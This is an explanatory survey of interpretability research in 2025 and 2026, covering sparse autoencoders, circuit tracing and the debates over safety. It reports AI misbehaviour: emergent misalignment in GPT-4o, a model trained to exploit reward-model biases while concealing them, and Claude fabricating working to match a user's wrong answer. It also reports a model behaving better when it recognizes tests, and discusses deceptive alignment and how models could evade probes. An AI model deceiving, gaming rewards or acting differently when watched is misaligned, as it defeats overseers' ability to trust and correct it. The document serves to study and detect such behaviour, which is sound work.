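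They tested whether adding SAE probes to the five baseline methods improved results. For each data set, they picked the method that did best on validation data and measured its performance on separate test data. With plenty of balanced examples, they selected an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance was slightly lower than with the baselines alone.

The harder conditions gave no better results:

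| Condition | What the researchers changed | Result for SAE probes |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce data | As few as 2 training examples | No average gain |
| Unbalanced classes | Positive examples made up 5 to 95 percent | No average gain |
| Wrong labels | Flipped up to half of the training labels | No average gain over a linear probe |
| Unfamiliar data | Tested on altered prompts, such as translations or cartoon characters in place of historical figures | Often worse than a linear probe |

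Irrelevant entries caused some of the failures on unfamiliar data. In a task of detecting whether a sentence contained "living room", one of the probe's eight entries responded to materials for scientific experiments. When the team had a language model rank the entries by relevance and kept only the most relevant, the probe improved on this task and on a logical inference task.

SAEs also seemed helpful for finding mislabeled data and accidental patterns, until the team found simpler methods that worked about as well. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* describes this as a recurring pattern. The researchers had hoped SAEs would do better and were misled by promising results, but the advantage disappeared once they worked hard on a baseline.

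### Steering against simple prompting

The Golden Gate Bridge version of Claude had made steering the best-known use of SAEs. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared SAE steering with other ways of making a model discuss a concept. It used 500 concepts for each of four layers, two in Gemma 2 2B and two in Gemma 2 9B. The concepts came from the published labels of Gemma Scope entries, so each had an SAE entry that was supposed to represent it.

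To steer with an SAE, the team added the entry's direction to the model's activations while it answered an ordinary request. To steer by prompting, they put an instruction written by a language model before the request. A language model then gave each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the request and being fluent. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three, so ratings of 2, 2 and 1 gave 1.5, and a 0 on any one gave 0.

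The team also tested how well each method detected a concept in text. They measured this by the AUC, the probability that the method ranks a random text containing the concept above a random text without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of retraining | Not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, the team's own method | 0.938 | 0.543 |
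| Difference between average activations with and without the concept | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE entry chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE entry chosen with labeled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |

The last two rows test the dictionary separately from its labels. When Wu and colleagues used labeled examples to find the best entry for each concept, detection improved greatly, which implies that many of the original labels were poor. They acknowledged that the automated labels were often shallow and that this partly explained the SAEs' results. But the better-chosen entries did not improve steering, and in detection they barely beat a classifier that only counted words, which scored 0.914.

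### Google DeepMind's change of course

In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which had built Gemma Scope, published negative results on SAEs. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues argued that if SAEs were going to help with hard problems such as detecting deception, they should already help with something measurable.

The team chose to detect harmful intent in requests to a chat model, using Gemma 2 9B. A request counted as harmful even if a jailbreak, text meant to trick a model into complying, had worked. The 4,046 training examples included harmful and harmless requests. Some harmful ones included jailbreaks, and some harmless ones contained harmful text but only asked, for example, how many words it had. Another 3,850 examples came from other data sets and used tricks not in the training data, such as a request to repeat the text in capitals.

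An ordinary linear probe was almost perfect, with an AUC of 1.0 on the training and validation data and 0.999 on the unfamiliar data. A probe that used a single SAE entry could not fit even the training data well. SAE probes that used about 20 entries did well on data like the training set but distinctly worse on the unfamiliar data. The team had expected SAE probes to do better than the linear probe on the unfamiliar data, for much the same reason as Kantamneni and colleagues.

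The original dictionaries had not been trained on a chat model's own replies, so the team trained them further on conversations that included such replies. This closed only about half the gap. Smith and colleagues also trained linear probes on the autoencoder's reconstruction instead of the original activations. The AUC fell by only 0.0018 on familiar test data but by 0.048 on the unfamiliar data, which suggests that the autoencoder had discarded some relevant information.

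The team could not tell why this happened. The dictionaries might have lacked the right directions, or harmful intent might not be a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case even a perfect dictionary would not help. But a linear probe had found a usable direction where the SAE had not.

The researchers did find one use for the SAEs, which was revealing a flaw in their data. A latent that seemed to respond to question marks was among the best at separating harmful from harmless requests, because only the harmless set contained questions. The researchers corrected the data before running the comparison, and the correction also helped the linear probes.

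The team announced that it was "deprioritising fundamental SAE research for the moment", meaning research to understand and improve the method itself. It planned to keep using SAEs as a tool and did not say others should stop working on them. Its new topics would include comparing different versions of a model, studying models deliberately trained to deceive, and interpreting models that reason at length. It would consider returning to fundamental SAE research if someone made real progress on the method's main flaws.

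Smith and colleagues said their probing results alone would not have justified this change. They also cited the studies by Kantamneni's and Wu's groups, a failed attempt to use SAEs to remove dangerous knowledge from a model, and the small number of convincing successes. They thought SAEs and related methods such as transcoders were unlikely to transform interpretability soon, and speculated that the field had invested too much in them.

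### Replies in defense of the method

Samuel Marks, who had led the work on sparse feature circuits, objected that the probing experiment tested the wrong thing. He argued that even if an SAE perfectly separated a model's activations into readable concepts, a classifier limited to a few of them might not generalize better than an ordinary probe. He thought the result was evidence against a theory about classifiers, and that there had been little reason to expect interpretability to help in this case.

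A member of Google DeepMind's team replied that harmful intent was a concept people cared about, and that a large gap meant the SAE had failed to isolate it. Marks's point is logically correct, since the experiment can't distinguish a bad dictionary from a bad theory of generalization. But it is a weaker defense of SAEs in practice, because the linear probe is still the better choice for monitoring harmful requests.

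Marks preferred tests in which a person reads the entries and decides which ones a classifier may use. He and his colleagues had removed gender bias from a classifier this way, without data labeled for gender. He admitted that deleting gendered words also worked well on that task, so the result was a weaker demonstration than he had thought. Both sides agreed that SAEs were better understood as a tool for grouping activations, like other clustering methods, than as a way to find a model's true directions.

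*Position* (2025) defends SAEs more broadly. In probing and steering, a researcher starts with a known concept and wants to detect or produce it. Supervised methods have an obvious advantage there because they train on examples of that concept. An SAE doesn't need concepts to be specified in advance, so it can suggest ones that nobody had thought to look for, such as an unexpected cause of bias in a model's outputs or an unknown predictor of disease.

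This distinction fits most of the negative results, but SAEs still need to be compared with simpler methods. Google DeepMind's question marks were the kind of unexpected pattern that *Position* describes, yet Kantamneni and colleagues had found similar patterns by looking at the text that most activated an ordinary probe. In an exercise where teams searched a model for a hidden objective, partly with SAEs, Marks reported that searching the training data by meaning was also a good baseline.

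Better methods narrowed some of the gaps. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, returned to *AxBench*, used labeled data to select and describe SAE entries, and reported steering scores close to LoRA's. However, LoRA scored well below prompting in the original comparison, and the need for labeled data removes part of the reason for using an SAE.

Anthropic kept using SAEs and transcoders, which became the basis of its circuit tracing. Its researchers reported that SAE probes had a slight advantage in detecting misuse of biology. These probes used each SAE feature's highest activation across the prompt, so they could use evidence from many tokens. Kantamneni and colleagues found that ordinary probes that can attend to several tokens did about as well.

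### New dictionaries and a discontinued product

Google DeepMind also continued to train autoencoders. In December 2025 it released *Gemma Scope 2*, a much more extensive collection for the Gemma 3 models. It covers every layer of five model sizes, from 270 million to 27 billion weights, in both original and chat versions. Most of the dictionaries have about 16,000 or 262,000 entries, and some have a million. The collection also includes transcoders for every layer. According to Open Source For You's *Google DeepMind Open Sources Gemma Scope 2*, the work involved about 110 petabytes of stored data and more than a trillion trained parameters.

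The new dictionaries used Matryoshka training, named after the nested Russian dolls, which was meant to reduce absorption. The first part of the dictionary has to reconstruct the activations without the rest. A general entry such as "starts with L" therefore has to activate on "lion" even if a narrower entry later in the list covers that word, because the shorter dictionary would otherwise reconstruct it with an error.

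In the technical paper *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) explained that they were responding to a surge of research using SAEs to study complex behavior and trace circuits. They were still "less excited about fundamental research into new SAE architectures", and listed finding tasks that allow comparison with simple baselines as an open problem. In *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, the Google DeepMind team repeated that research into new architectures remained a low priority. Google DeepMind had thus stopped trying to perfect the method, though it still put substantial resources into supplying it to others.

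Goodfire withdrew one of its SAE products. In September 2024 it had released an interface that let anyone strengthen or weaken dictionary entries in Llama 3 8B and see how the model's answers changed. Goodfire's *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders* reported at the time that some entries changed the model's behavior reliably, while others that looked very similar had little or no effect. In February 2026 the company added a notice that it had deprecated the interface and the accompanying programming service, without giving a reason.

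## Circuit tracing and the study of production models, 2025 to 2026

In March 2025, the same month Google DeepMind cut back its research on sparse autoencoders, Anthropic published two papers built on transcoders. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) presented a method for following a model's computation on one prompt. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's small commercial model.

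### From transcoders to attribution graphs

An ordinary transcoder imitates one MLP. If a model strengthens the same feature over several layers, a set of ordinary transcoders represents this as a long chain of near-duplicates. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the result was a seven-step path made up entirely of Copenhagen features.

A feature in a cross-layer transcoder reads the residual stream at one layer but can contribute to the output of that layer's MLP and of every later one. For the third layer, for example:

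reconstructed output of MLP 3 = contributions of layer 1 features + layer 2 features + layer 3 features

A cross-layer transcoder is trained to minimize the squared error over all the MLPs together, plus a sparsity penalty. A drawback is that the shorter path it finds may not be the one the model uses. Ordinary transcoders had shown Copenhagen and Denmark features strengthening each other from layer to layer, but the cross-layer version collapsed the Copenhagen features into the first layer and hid this interaction.

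Anthropic trained cross-layer transcoders with up to 10 million features for an 18-layer research model and up to 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku. It then built a "replacement model" by substituting the transcoder's reconstruction for every MLP. With the largest transcoder for the 18-layer model, the replacement's most likely next token matched the original's on 50 percent of test prompts, which excluded easy prompts where the original model was at least 80 percent confident.

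The replacement model disagreed with the original half the time, making it too unreliable for studying the original, so the researchers corrected it separately for each prompt. They added an error term to each reconstruction, equal to whatever the transcoder had missed. They also ran the original model on the prompt, recorded its attention patterns and layer normalization factors, and held these fixed in the replacement. The corrected replacement gives exactly the original's output on that prompt, but the corrections guarantee this match, so it isn't evidence that the two models work in the same way.

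Holding these parts fixed lets researchers calculate one feature's influence on another by multiplying the earlier feature's activation by a weight, much as Dunefsky and colleagues had done with ordinary transcoders. The weight sums the effects along every route from one feature to the other through the residual stream and the attention heads. A feature's input is the sum of the influences on it. If a "Texas" feature receives 3 from a "Dallas" feature, 1 from a "state" feature and −0.5 from an error term, its input is 3.5. Its activation is also 3.5 if that exceeds the feature's threshold.

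The attribution graph has a node for each active feature, input token, error term and likely output, and an arrow for each influence of one node on another. Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows. A pruning program removes the nodes and arrows that matter least to the output. By default, this leaves about a tenth of the nodes and loses about 20 percent of the behavior the graph explains. Researchers then label the remaining features and manually group those that play the same role.

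The finished graph is a hypothesis about the original model. To test it, researchers strengthen or suppress groups of features in that model and check whether other features and the output change as the graph predicts.

### The capital of the state containing Dallas

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It could first identify the state as Texas and then recall the capital of Texas, or it could have memorized a link between Dallas and Austin.

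In the attribution graph, features for "Dallas" activated features for "Texas", and features for "capital" activated a group of features that make the model more likely to name a capital city. The "Texas" and "name a capital" groups together activated features that promote the word "Austin". The graph also contained a direct positive connection from the "Dallas" features to "Austin".

Lindsey and colleagues chose their labels and groups first, then intervened in Claude 3.5 Haiku itself:

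| Intervention | Effect |
|---|---|
| Suppress "Dallas" | "Texas" weakened, "name a capital" barely changed, and the model named other state capitals |
| Suppress "capital" | "Name a capital" weakened and "Texas" barely changed |
| Suppress "name a capital" | The model continued with words that were not capitals |
| Suppress "Texas" and activate "California" | The model answered "Sacramento" |

The "California" features came from the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas". The last test is the most convincing because the prompt still mentioned Dallas, so a model that relied only on a memorized link would have kept answering "Austin". The researchers could also swap in features for places that were not US states, but had to activate them more strongly.

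### Planning a rhyme and adding two numbers

Claude appeared to consider possible rhymes before writing a line of verse. The team had expected it to improvise the rhyme at the end of the line, because a language model writes one token at a time. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Claude continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active on the line break, before Claude had written any of the second line. The "rabbit" features also contributed to the earlier choice of "like".

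When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", Claude wrote a different line that ended in "habit". They also activated features for "rabbit" or "green" in 25 randomly chosen poems, and Claude ended the line with the inserted word 70 percent of the time. In the carrot poem, the intervention worked only at the line break. The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Claude may not always plan, or the transcoder may lack features for some of the words.

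For 36 + 59, the graph showed two calculations running in parallel. One estimated the answer as near 92. The other used a feature for adding a number that ends in 6 to a number that ends in 9, which activated features for sums ending in 5. Together they gave 95. When the researchers suppressed the features for the final 6, the model answered 98, as if it had added 9 and 9 but kept the right tens digit. Suppressing the final 9 gave 91, although the same reasoning predicts 92, so the graph did not capture everything.

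When the team asked Claude how it had got the answer, it described the school method of adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1. The graph for the original answer showed no such procedure. Lindsey and colleagues explain that a model learns to describe arithmetic by imitating explanations in its training text, but learns to do arithmetic through a separate process that it cannot observe. The mismatch is therefore not evidence that Claude was hiding anything.

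A harder problem produced a more worrying mismatch. A user asked Claude to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5 and said they had got 4. Claude cannot calculate this cosine directly. According to the graph, it divided the user's 4 by 5 and presented the result, 0.8, as the cosine. When the researchers changed the user's suggested answer, Claude's working changed to fit it.

The same features also contributed to tasks that do not look like arithmetic. The "6 plus 9" feature was active when Claude predicted the year in a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so the year of volume 36 is 1959 plus 36, or 1995. Replacing the feature with one for "9 plus 9" changed the prediction to 1998. This reuse is evidence that the feature represents a general operation, which a test on sums alone could not have shown.

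### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues estimated that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases came from that quarter, so they show that these mechanisms exist in Claude, but not how common they are.

Part of the remainder is reconstruction error. By Anthropic's measure, the largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had an error of 21.7 percent, compared with 11.5 percent for the 18-layer model's transcoder. When a user asked for malware in scrambled spelling, Claude refused, but nearly all the nodes on the request were error terms, so the researchers could not trace what had triggered the refusal.

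A more basic gap is that the graphs do not explain why the model attends to particular earlier words. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Claude predicts "Sally". The graph shows that the prediction came from the earlier "Sally", but not that the model attended to it because "Aunt" had come before it. Anthropic's 2021 work on induction heads had explained this step, and Ameisen and colleagues acknowledged that the new method could seem like a regression. On a multiple-choice question about the end of World War II, the graph traced the answer "B" to the letter B in the question, without showing how Claude determined that B was correct.

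The replacement model can also compute its results differently from the original. When the researchers made the same change in both, the effects were similar one layer later but diverged over the following layers. The features were also often narrower than the concepts the researchers wanted to study. Claude completed twelve prompts with "during", but no single feature promoting that word was active on all twelve. Researchers had to group such features by hand, which took work and left room for subjective choices.

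When a graph did work, it saved a lot of time. A practiced user could often find the main mechanism within ten minutes and understand the overall picture within an hour or two, although testing it took longer.

In May 2025, Anthropic released circuit-tracing software for open models. *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) credits the work to participants in Anthropic's fellowship program, working with Decode Research. Neuronpedia hosts the interactive graphs. The library, described on PyPI as *circuit-tracer*, computes a graph from ready-made transcoders and lets users change features and observe the output, so people outside Anthropic can test graphs as well as produce them.

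### OpenAI's persona features

Researchers outside OpenAI found that training GPT-4o further on code with security holes made it give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, a failure called emergent misalignment. OpenAI's researchers used sparse autoencoders to explain it in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025). In one example from the paper, a version of GPT-4o trained on bad advice about car repairs suggested robbing a bank when a user needed money quickly.

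The team compared the model before and after the harmful training:

1. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million entries on GPT-4o's middle layer, using text from its original training.
2. They ran both versions of the model on 44 test questions and picked the 1,000 entries whose average activation had risen most.
3. They added each entry's direction to the original model's activations and subtracted it from the misaligned model's, and kept the ten entries that controlled the behavior best.

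The strongest of the ten features was most active on toxic speech by morally dubious characters, so the team called it "toxic persona". Adding it made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and subtracting it made the misaligned versions behave better. Several of the others responded to sarcasm.

The researchers proposed that GPT-4o learned to imitate many kinds of character from its original training text. A villain is more likely than a helpful assistant to give bad advice, so training on bad advice strengthens the villain character and the rest of its behavior.

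The toxic persona feature also served as an early warning, becoming more active when only 5 percent of the training examples were bad and the team's test for misalignment still scored zero. Misalignment appeared when 25 percent of the health advice or 75 percent of the code was bad. Training on secure code for 35 short steps nearly eliminated it.

This is one of the better practical results for sparse autoencoders, and the team said it had made faster progress with them than with simpler methods. But the researchers already knew what misbehavior to look for and could easily provoke it, and the harmful training was brief. An auditor may have none of these advantages. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found related features in four open models. Strengthening a single feature caused an aligned model to give misaligned answers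 up to 62 percent of the time. When they searched a million web documents for text connected to these features, they found recurring stories about villains and domination, which supports OpenAI's explanation.

### Transformers made mostly of zeros

OpenAI also tried training models to be easier to understand, as Anthropic had with softmax linear units. For *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, November 2025), the team trained small transformers on Python code and, after each training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each neuron had only a few connections to trace.

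The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks, each with two possible next tokens. For each task, they searched for the smallest part of the model that could still perform it while everything else was fixed at its average activation. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model that predicted text equally well. Removing only the circuit from the full model badly damaged performance on the task.

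One circuit decides whether to close a piece of quoted text with a single or a double quotation mark. It has 12 nodes and 9 connections:

1. In the first MLP, one neuron is active on any opening quotation mark. A second is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. An attention head in a later layer uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark.
3. The head copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the text, where the model predicts the matching mark.

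Another circuit tracks how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over the preceding text. From this, the researchers predicted that a long list would dilute the average and make the model close too few brackets, and it did. This was a demanding test of the circuit because they had not yet seen the mistake. Long lists also caused the same mistake in ordinary models of similar ability.

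Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of similar ability, and Gao and colleagues do not expect them ever to match the leading models. At a fixed size, sparser weights made the models easier to interpret but less capable. Larger models improved this trade-off, but the team had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. The team interpreted three circuits by hand, all from tasks chosen because they looked simple.

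To connect this work to ordinary models, the researchers trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary four-layer one, with "bridges" that translate between their activations. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and applied the translated change to the ordinary model, it became much more likely to use the other mark. The effect was weaker in a second test.

Gao and colleagues argued that attribution graphs are simple because they hide computations that researchers only partly understand, so a graph may partly reflect the tool that produced it. Their own circuits consist of a model's actual weights, but the models are far less capable than Claude. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) later reported that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in weight-sparse models can be explained one at a time, which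 is not true of ordinary models. Olah had named explaining every weight as one sign of a complete understanding.

### Interpretability in model audits

To see whether auditors could find a model's secret goal, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic built a model with one in early 2025. They first trained it on invented documents about the biases of reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. One bias was a preference for chocolate in recipes. They then trained the model to exploit some of these biases and penalized it for mentioning them. It also began to exploit others that appeared only in the documents.

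Four teams investigated the model without knowing its goal. Three of them found it, using methods that included sparse autoencoders, behavioral tests and searches of the training data. The fourth could only chat with the model, and failed. The exercise showed that access to both a model's internals and its training data helped, but it could not show how much interpretability contributed.

Lindsey and colleagues then traced how the goal affected the model's answers. When the model read ordinary text, one feature was active almost exclusively on documents about the biases, but it was active in all 100 short conversations they tried, whatever the subject. When they gave the model the same questions without the conversation format, the feature was active for only one of them. Training had apparently attached the goal to the model's role as an assistant.

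The model tended to end a poem with an extra verse about the poem itself. Suppressing the bias features cut the probability of starting such a verse from about 48 to 12 percent. The strongest influences on the model's tendency to suggest chocolate bypassed these features, although suppressing them still changed its suggested soup ingredient from chocolate to vegetables. Auditors who looked only at the bias features would have missed most of the mechanism behind this tendency.

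Anthropic also included interpretability research in its system cards, the reports that companies publish on a new model's abilities and risks. Researchers were concerned that Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, behaved well partly because it recognized when it was being tested. The model's answers alone could not settle this, so the researchers suppressed internal representations linked to recognizing tests. Misaligned behavior then increased in some tests.

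### The Jacobian lens and the global workspace

A graph for one prompt does not show which of its internal representations a model can report or reason with in general. Anthropic took up this question in July 2026 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026). The title refers to a neuroscience theory that the brain does most of its processing automatically, and that only a small part of the information enters a "workspace" where many systems can use it. In this theory, people can report what is in the workspace, hold it in mind and reason with it.

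To look for something similar in Claude, the team developed the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. A Jacobian is a table of how much each output of a calculation changes when each input changes slightly. MindBlog's *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (2026) explains that the lens measures an activation's average causal effect on the model's eventual outputs across many contexts. Suppose a small increase along one direction in the activations raises the score of "France" by 0.3, 0.1 and 0.2 in three texts, an average of 0.2. If the average is smaller for other words, the direction tends to make the model output "France".

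Unlike the older logit lens, the J-lens accounts for the effect of the later layers. It identifies what a model is ready to say, even if the model does not say it next. The researchers called the set of representations it identifies the J-space, and found it in a band of middle layers.

In some experiments, Anthropic's researchers tested whether Claude uses the J-space to reason. They reported that once "France" is active there, Claude can use it to recall the country's capital, currency or continent. The J-space also carries intermediate reasoning steps that Claude does not write down, and its representations affect Claude's performance even though they are smaller than others in the same layers.

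In the main test, the team prevented Claude from using the J-space. Claude could still converse fluently, use correct grammar and recall simple facts, but it lost what Anthropic called its "higher-order cognitive functions". General damage from unusual activations would probably have affected grammar and fluency too, so the selective loss is good evidence that the J-space has a specific role.

Anthropic invited outside experts to comment, including Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who had helped to develop the workspace theory. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (Dehaene and Naccache, 2026), they explain that they exchanged several rounds of questions with Jack Lindsey of Anthropic while the report was still changing, partly in response to these exchanges.

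The theory was proposed to explain conscious access in people, so readers asked whether Claude was conscious. The experiments test what the representations do, and they would give the same results whether or not Claude experiences anything. Hugging Face's *J-Space*, which reproduces a small example on an open model, concludes that the work neither demonstrates nor rules out subjective experience in Claude.

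## Why researchers have said the work matters for safety

Mechanistic interpretability researchers cited safety as a motive from early on. Bereska and Gavves write that this motive and the aim of reverse engineering whole networks distinguish the field from other research on model internals. The basic argument is that behavioral tests can miss the reasons for a model's behavior. The hardest case is deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well while developers are training or testing it but would pursue other goals if it could. Such a model might pass every behavioral test, so researchers hoped to find evidence of the deception in its activations and weights. They made most of these arguments in essays and forum posts, often tentatively.

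### Olah's four uses for interpretability

Hubinger (2019), in *Chris Olah’s Views on AGI Safety*, described how Olah thought the research could help. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, wrote the post after long discussions with Olah, who called it "pretty accurate" in the comments and credited many of the ideas to colleagues. The post lists four uses, in Olah's order of importance:

1. **Auditing.** Before releasing a model, developers check what it has learned. If it has learned something dangerous, they discard it and try again.
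2. **Deliberate design.** Researchers improve models by understanding why they work, not by trial and error. Olah compared current practice to building bridges by piling up wood. Someone who had never seen an engineer analyze a bridge might not realize what there was to worry about in a bigger one.
3. **Feedback on process.** Developers train a model on how it reached an answer as well as on the answer, as teachers ask students to show their work.
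4. **Microscope AI.** People train a model to predict data, then study its internals to learn what it has discovered, and never let it act in the world. With Google Translate, for example, the useful product would be its implicit knowledge of languages, not its translations.

Olah's team at OpenAI practiced the first use, auditing, as a game. One researcher secretly altered a network, perhaps so that it labeled any image containing both a dog and a cat as a rifle. Another had to find the change using only interpretability tools, without looking at the network's mistakes. In 2025, Anthropic ran a similar test on a language model with a hidden objective. Hubinger added that auditing would help most if the model was not trying to deceive the tools, which excludes the hardest case, a deceptive model.

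Olah himself doubted that microscopes could compete with AI systems that act. In a later review of the post, Daniel Filan wrote that Go players had learned a lot from strong programs by studying their moves, but that, as far as he knew, nobody had learned anything new about Go from the programs' internals.

All four uses depend on people being able to understand large networks. Olah imagined translating a network into readable code, perhaps as long as the Linux kernel. His colleague Gabriel Goh explained that the code should be able to replace the original network with no loss of accuracy. Olah also expected networks' concepts to become clearer as the networks became more capable, up to about human level, and then to become alien to people. His example was InceptionV1, which was easier to interpret than the older AlexNet. The 2023 comparison of nine image networks was evidence against this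 trend, because the newest designs scored worse than InceptionV1.

### Nanda's list and the dispute over auditing

By 2022 there were many more arguments. Nanda (2022), then at Anthropic, collected about 20 of them in *A Longlist of Theories of Impact for Interpretability*. A theory of impact is an account of how research would lead to a good outcome, in this case a lower risk of AI causing human extinction. Some of the new arguments were about people more than models. Rival developers might trust one another more if they could inspect one another's systems, and a clear example of a deceptive model might convince skeptics or help bring about a slowdown in AI development. Others were about prediction, such as warning of sudden jumps in models' abilities.

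Nanda wrote the list in a few hours and asked a small discussion group to rate each entry. The group rated helping other alignment research highest, followed by detecting deception, auditing a finished model and finding evidence for or against predicted dangers. It rated trust between developers lowest. Nanda warned readers not to take the ratings seriously.

The group's main disagreement was about when to use the tools. Nanda preferred to audit a finished model. Training gives a model feedback on its outputs but not on how its internal states look to an observer, so even a deceptive model whose outputs showed no sign of deception might not have learned to hide it internally. Others wanted to use the tools during training, to steer the model away from deception before it became good at deceiving.

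Under the second plan, training may make the tool unreliable. Suppose a probe measures deception along one direction in a model's activations, and training penalizes high readings. The model can lower the reading either by becoming honest or by representing deception along a direction the probe does not measure.

Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, preferred using interpretability tools during training to using them for audits. In the comments on Nanda's list, he argued that an audit has no "great story for wins". If the audit finds nothing wrong, the developer would have been just as safe without it. If it finds a fatal problem, the developer holds the model back, but a less careful company may release a similar one. In that case, the audit helps only if its result persuades other companies to stop. A year later, he added that he had undersold audits, because companies may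 feel less pressure to race if they know a rival audits its models thoroughly.

### Claims about every possible input

Olah's stated goal became more ambitious. In *Interpretability Dreams*, Olah (2023) wanted to be able to make claims such as "a model will never lie". Claims in machine learning are usually about averages. A test might show that a model lies in one of 10,000 conversations, but that is little evidence about unusual conversations the test did not include. Olah wanted claims that hold for every input, at least for deliberate failures, but admitted that it was unclear how to define "deliberate".

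Olah suggested that a complete list of a model's features might make it possible to cover "all model behavior" in some sense. Nobody can check every input, but someone might be able to go through every feature. Researchers call this enumerative safety. It would require solving superposition and extending the methods to very large models. He called the idea vague and highly speculative, with "a significant chance of not working".

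He also defended starting from small parts instead of looking directly for something like deception. An image network may have detectors for snouts, fur and eyes one layer before it has a detector for dog heads. A probe trained on the earlier layer can predict dog heads accurately from those parts, so a researcher might wrongly conclude that the layer already contains a dog-head feature. A researcher looking for a deception feature could make the same mistake.

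If there are too many features for people to read, AI systems could read them instead. Olah thought this might be necessary but preferred to avoid it, because the auditor would then need to trust the AI system.

### Segerie's objections and the replies

Segerie (2023), in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, answered Nanda's list almost point by point. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie taught courses in AI safety and regretted having directed too many students to interpretability. His general objection was that whatever people hoped to do with interpretability, they could probably do better without it. The main specific objections were:

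| Proposed use | Segerie's objection |
|---|---|
| Predicting future models | Researchers noticed grokking from test results and explained it only afterwards. Repeated random tokens also reveal when a model learns induction, without anyone looking inside. |
| Detecting deception | A model might deceive only when an opportunity arises, and have no plan to find beforehand. |
| Checking every feature | A feature for guns may only mean that the model can recognize a gun. Dangerous abilities such as hacking come from many harmless parts working together. |
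| Microscope AI | Discovering new facts usually takes experiments, which a system that never acts cannot do. |
| Trust between developers | Work on policy and public statements is a more direct way to get cooperation. |

He also thought the research could do harm, by giving people a false sense of control or by helping companies build more capable models. He thought it attracted too many newcomers as well. In one 2023 training program, 14 of the 16 final projects were on interpretability. He preferred policy work and designing systems that reason in plain English, so that people can read the reasoning.

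Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, replied that nobody could have listed the uses of electricity before understanding it, and that interpretability was the best route to a principled understanding of deep learning. Segerie objected that this argument "proves too much", since it would support almost any basic research. Ngo answered that interpretability had striking phenomena and rapid feedback from experiments, which not every field has. He agreed that too many junior researchers were probably working on it.

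Shah saw interpretability as a way to create new tools for other safety methods. For example, if two AI systems debate a question in front of a human judge, each could point to evidence about the other's internal reasoning as well as its stated arguments. Hubinger agreed that detecting deception with interpretability was very hard but thought the alternatives were harder, because a model can deceive without showing it in its visible reasoning. He also thought that good safety evaluations would probably require interpretability.

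Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research was more skeptical of the mechanistic approach and thought it would have to succeed very ambitiously to be useful. As a standard, he proposed that researchers should be able to pick a part of a model at random and account for 90 percent of what training had put into it. If they could do this for every part, a model rebuilt from the explanations would perform as well as one trained with 90 percent of the computing power. He estimated that the explanations for a model with a trillion weights would run to at least 100 million words, or about 200,000 pages. The published successes were far from this standard, and researchers had chosen which parts to explain rather than picking them at random.

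Greenblatt's standard is the most useful contribution to this exchange because researchers could measure their progress against it. Ngo's argument is reasonable, but no result in the next few years could refute it. Segerie's claim that simpler methods usually do better was also testable, and later comparisons of sparse autoencoders with ordinary probes mostly supported it. In a later review of his post, however, Segerie said that some of its claims were now incorrect and that he had become more optimistic, mainly because of sparse autoencoders. He still stood by his view of the field's priorities.

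### Amodei's goal for 2027

Amodei's *The Urgency of Interpretability* brought the argument to a much wider audience in 2025. He wanted an "MRI for AI", a checkup that would be likely to reveal a tendency to lie, a desire for power or a weakness that jailbreaks could exploit. Developers would scan a model, treat any problem with further training and scan it again. He also gave commercial reasons. For example, lenders may have to explain mortgage decisions, which would rule out systems that nobody can explain.

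Amodei took Nanda's side in the dispute about training. He compared interpretability to the test set in machine learning, the examples that researchers keep out of training so that they can accurately measure what a model has learned. If researchers trained directly on interpretability readings, the readings would no longer be an independent check on the model. Even repeatedly using the readings to decide how to change training would slowly leak information from the test into the model.

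Dario Amodei would "bet strongly" that a reliable MRI for AI would exist within 5 to 10 years, between 2030 and 2035. Anthropic's goal was that by 2027 "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems". The earlier date reflected his worry that AI systems equal to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive in 2026 or 2027. He therefore asked other companies to invest more in interpretability, and argued that export controls on chips could give democracies a lead of a year or two, part of which they could spend on this research.

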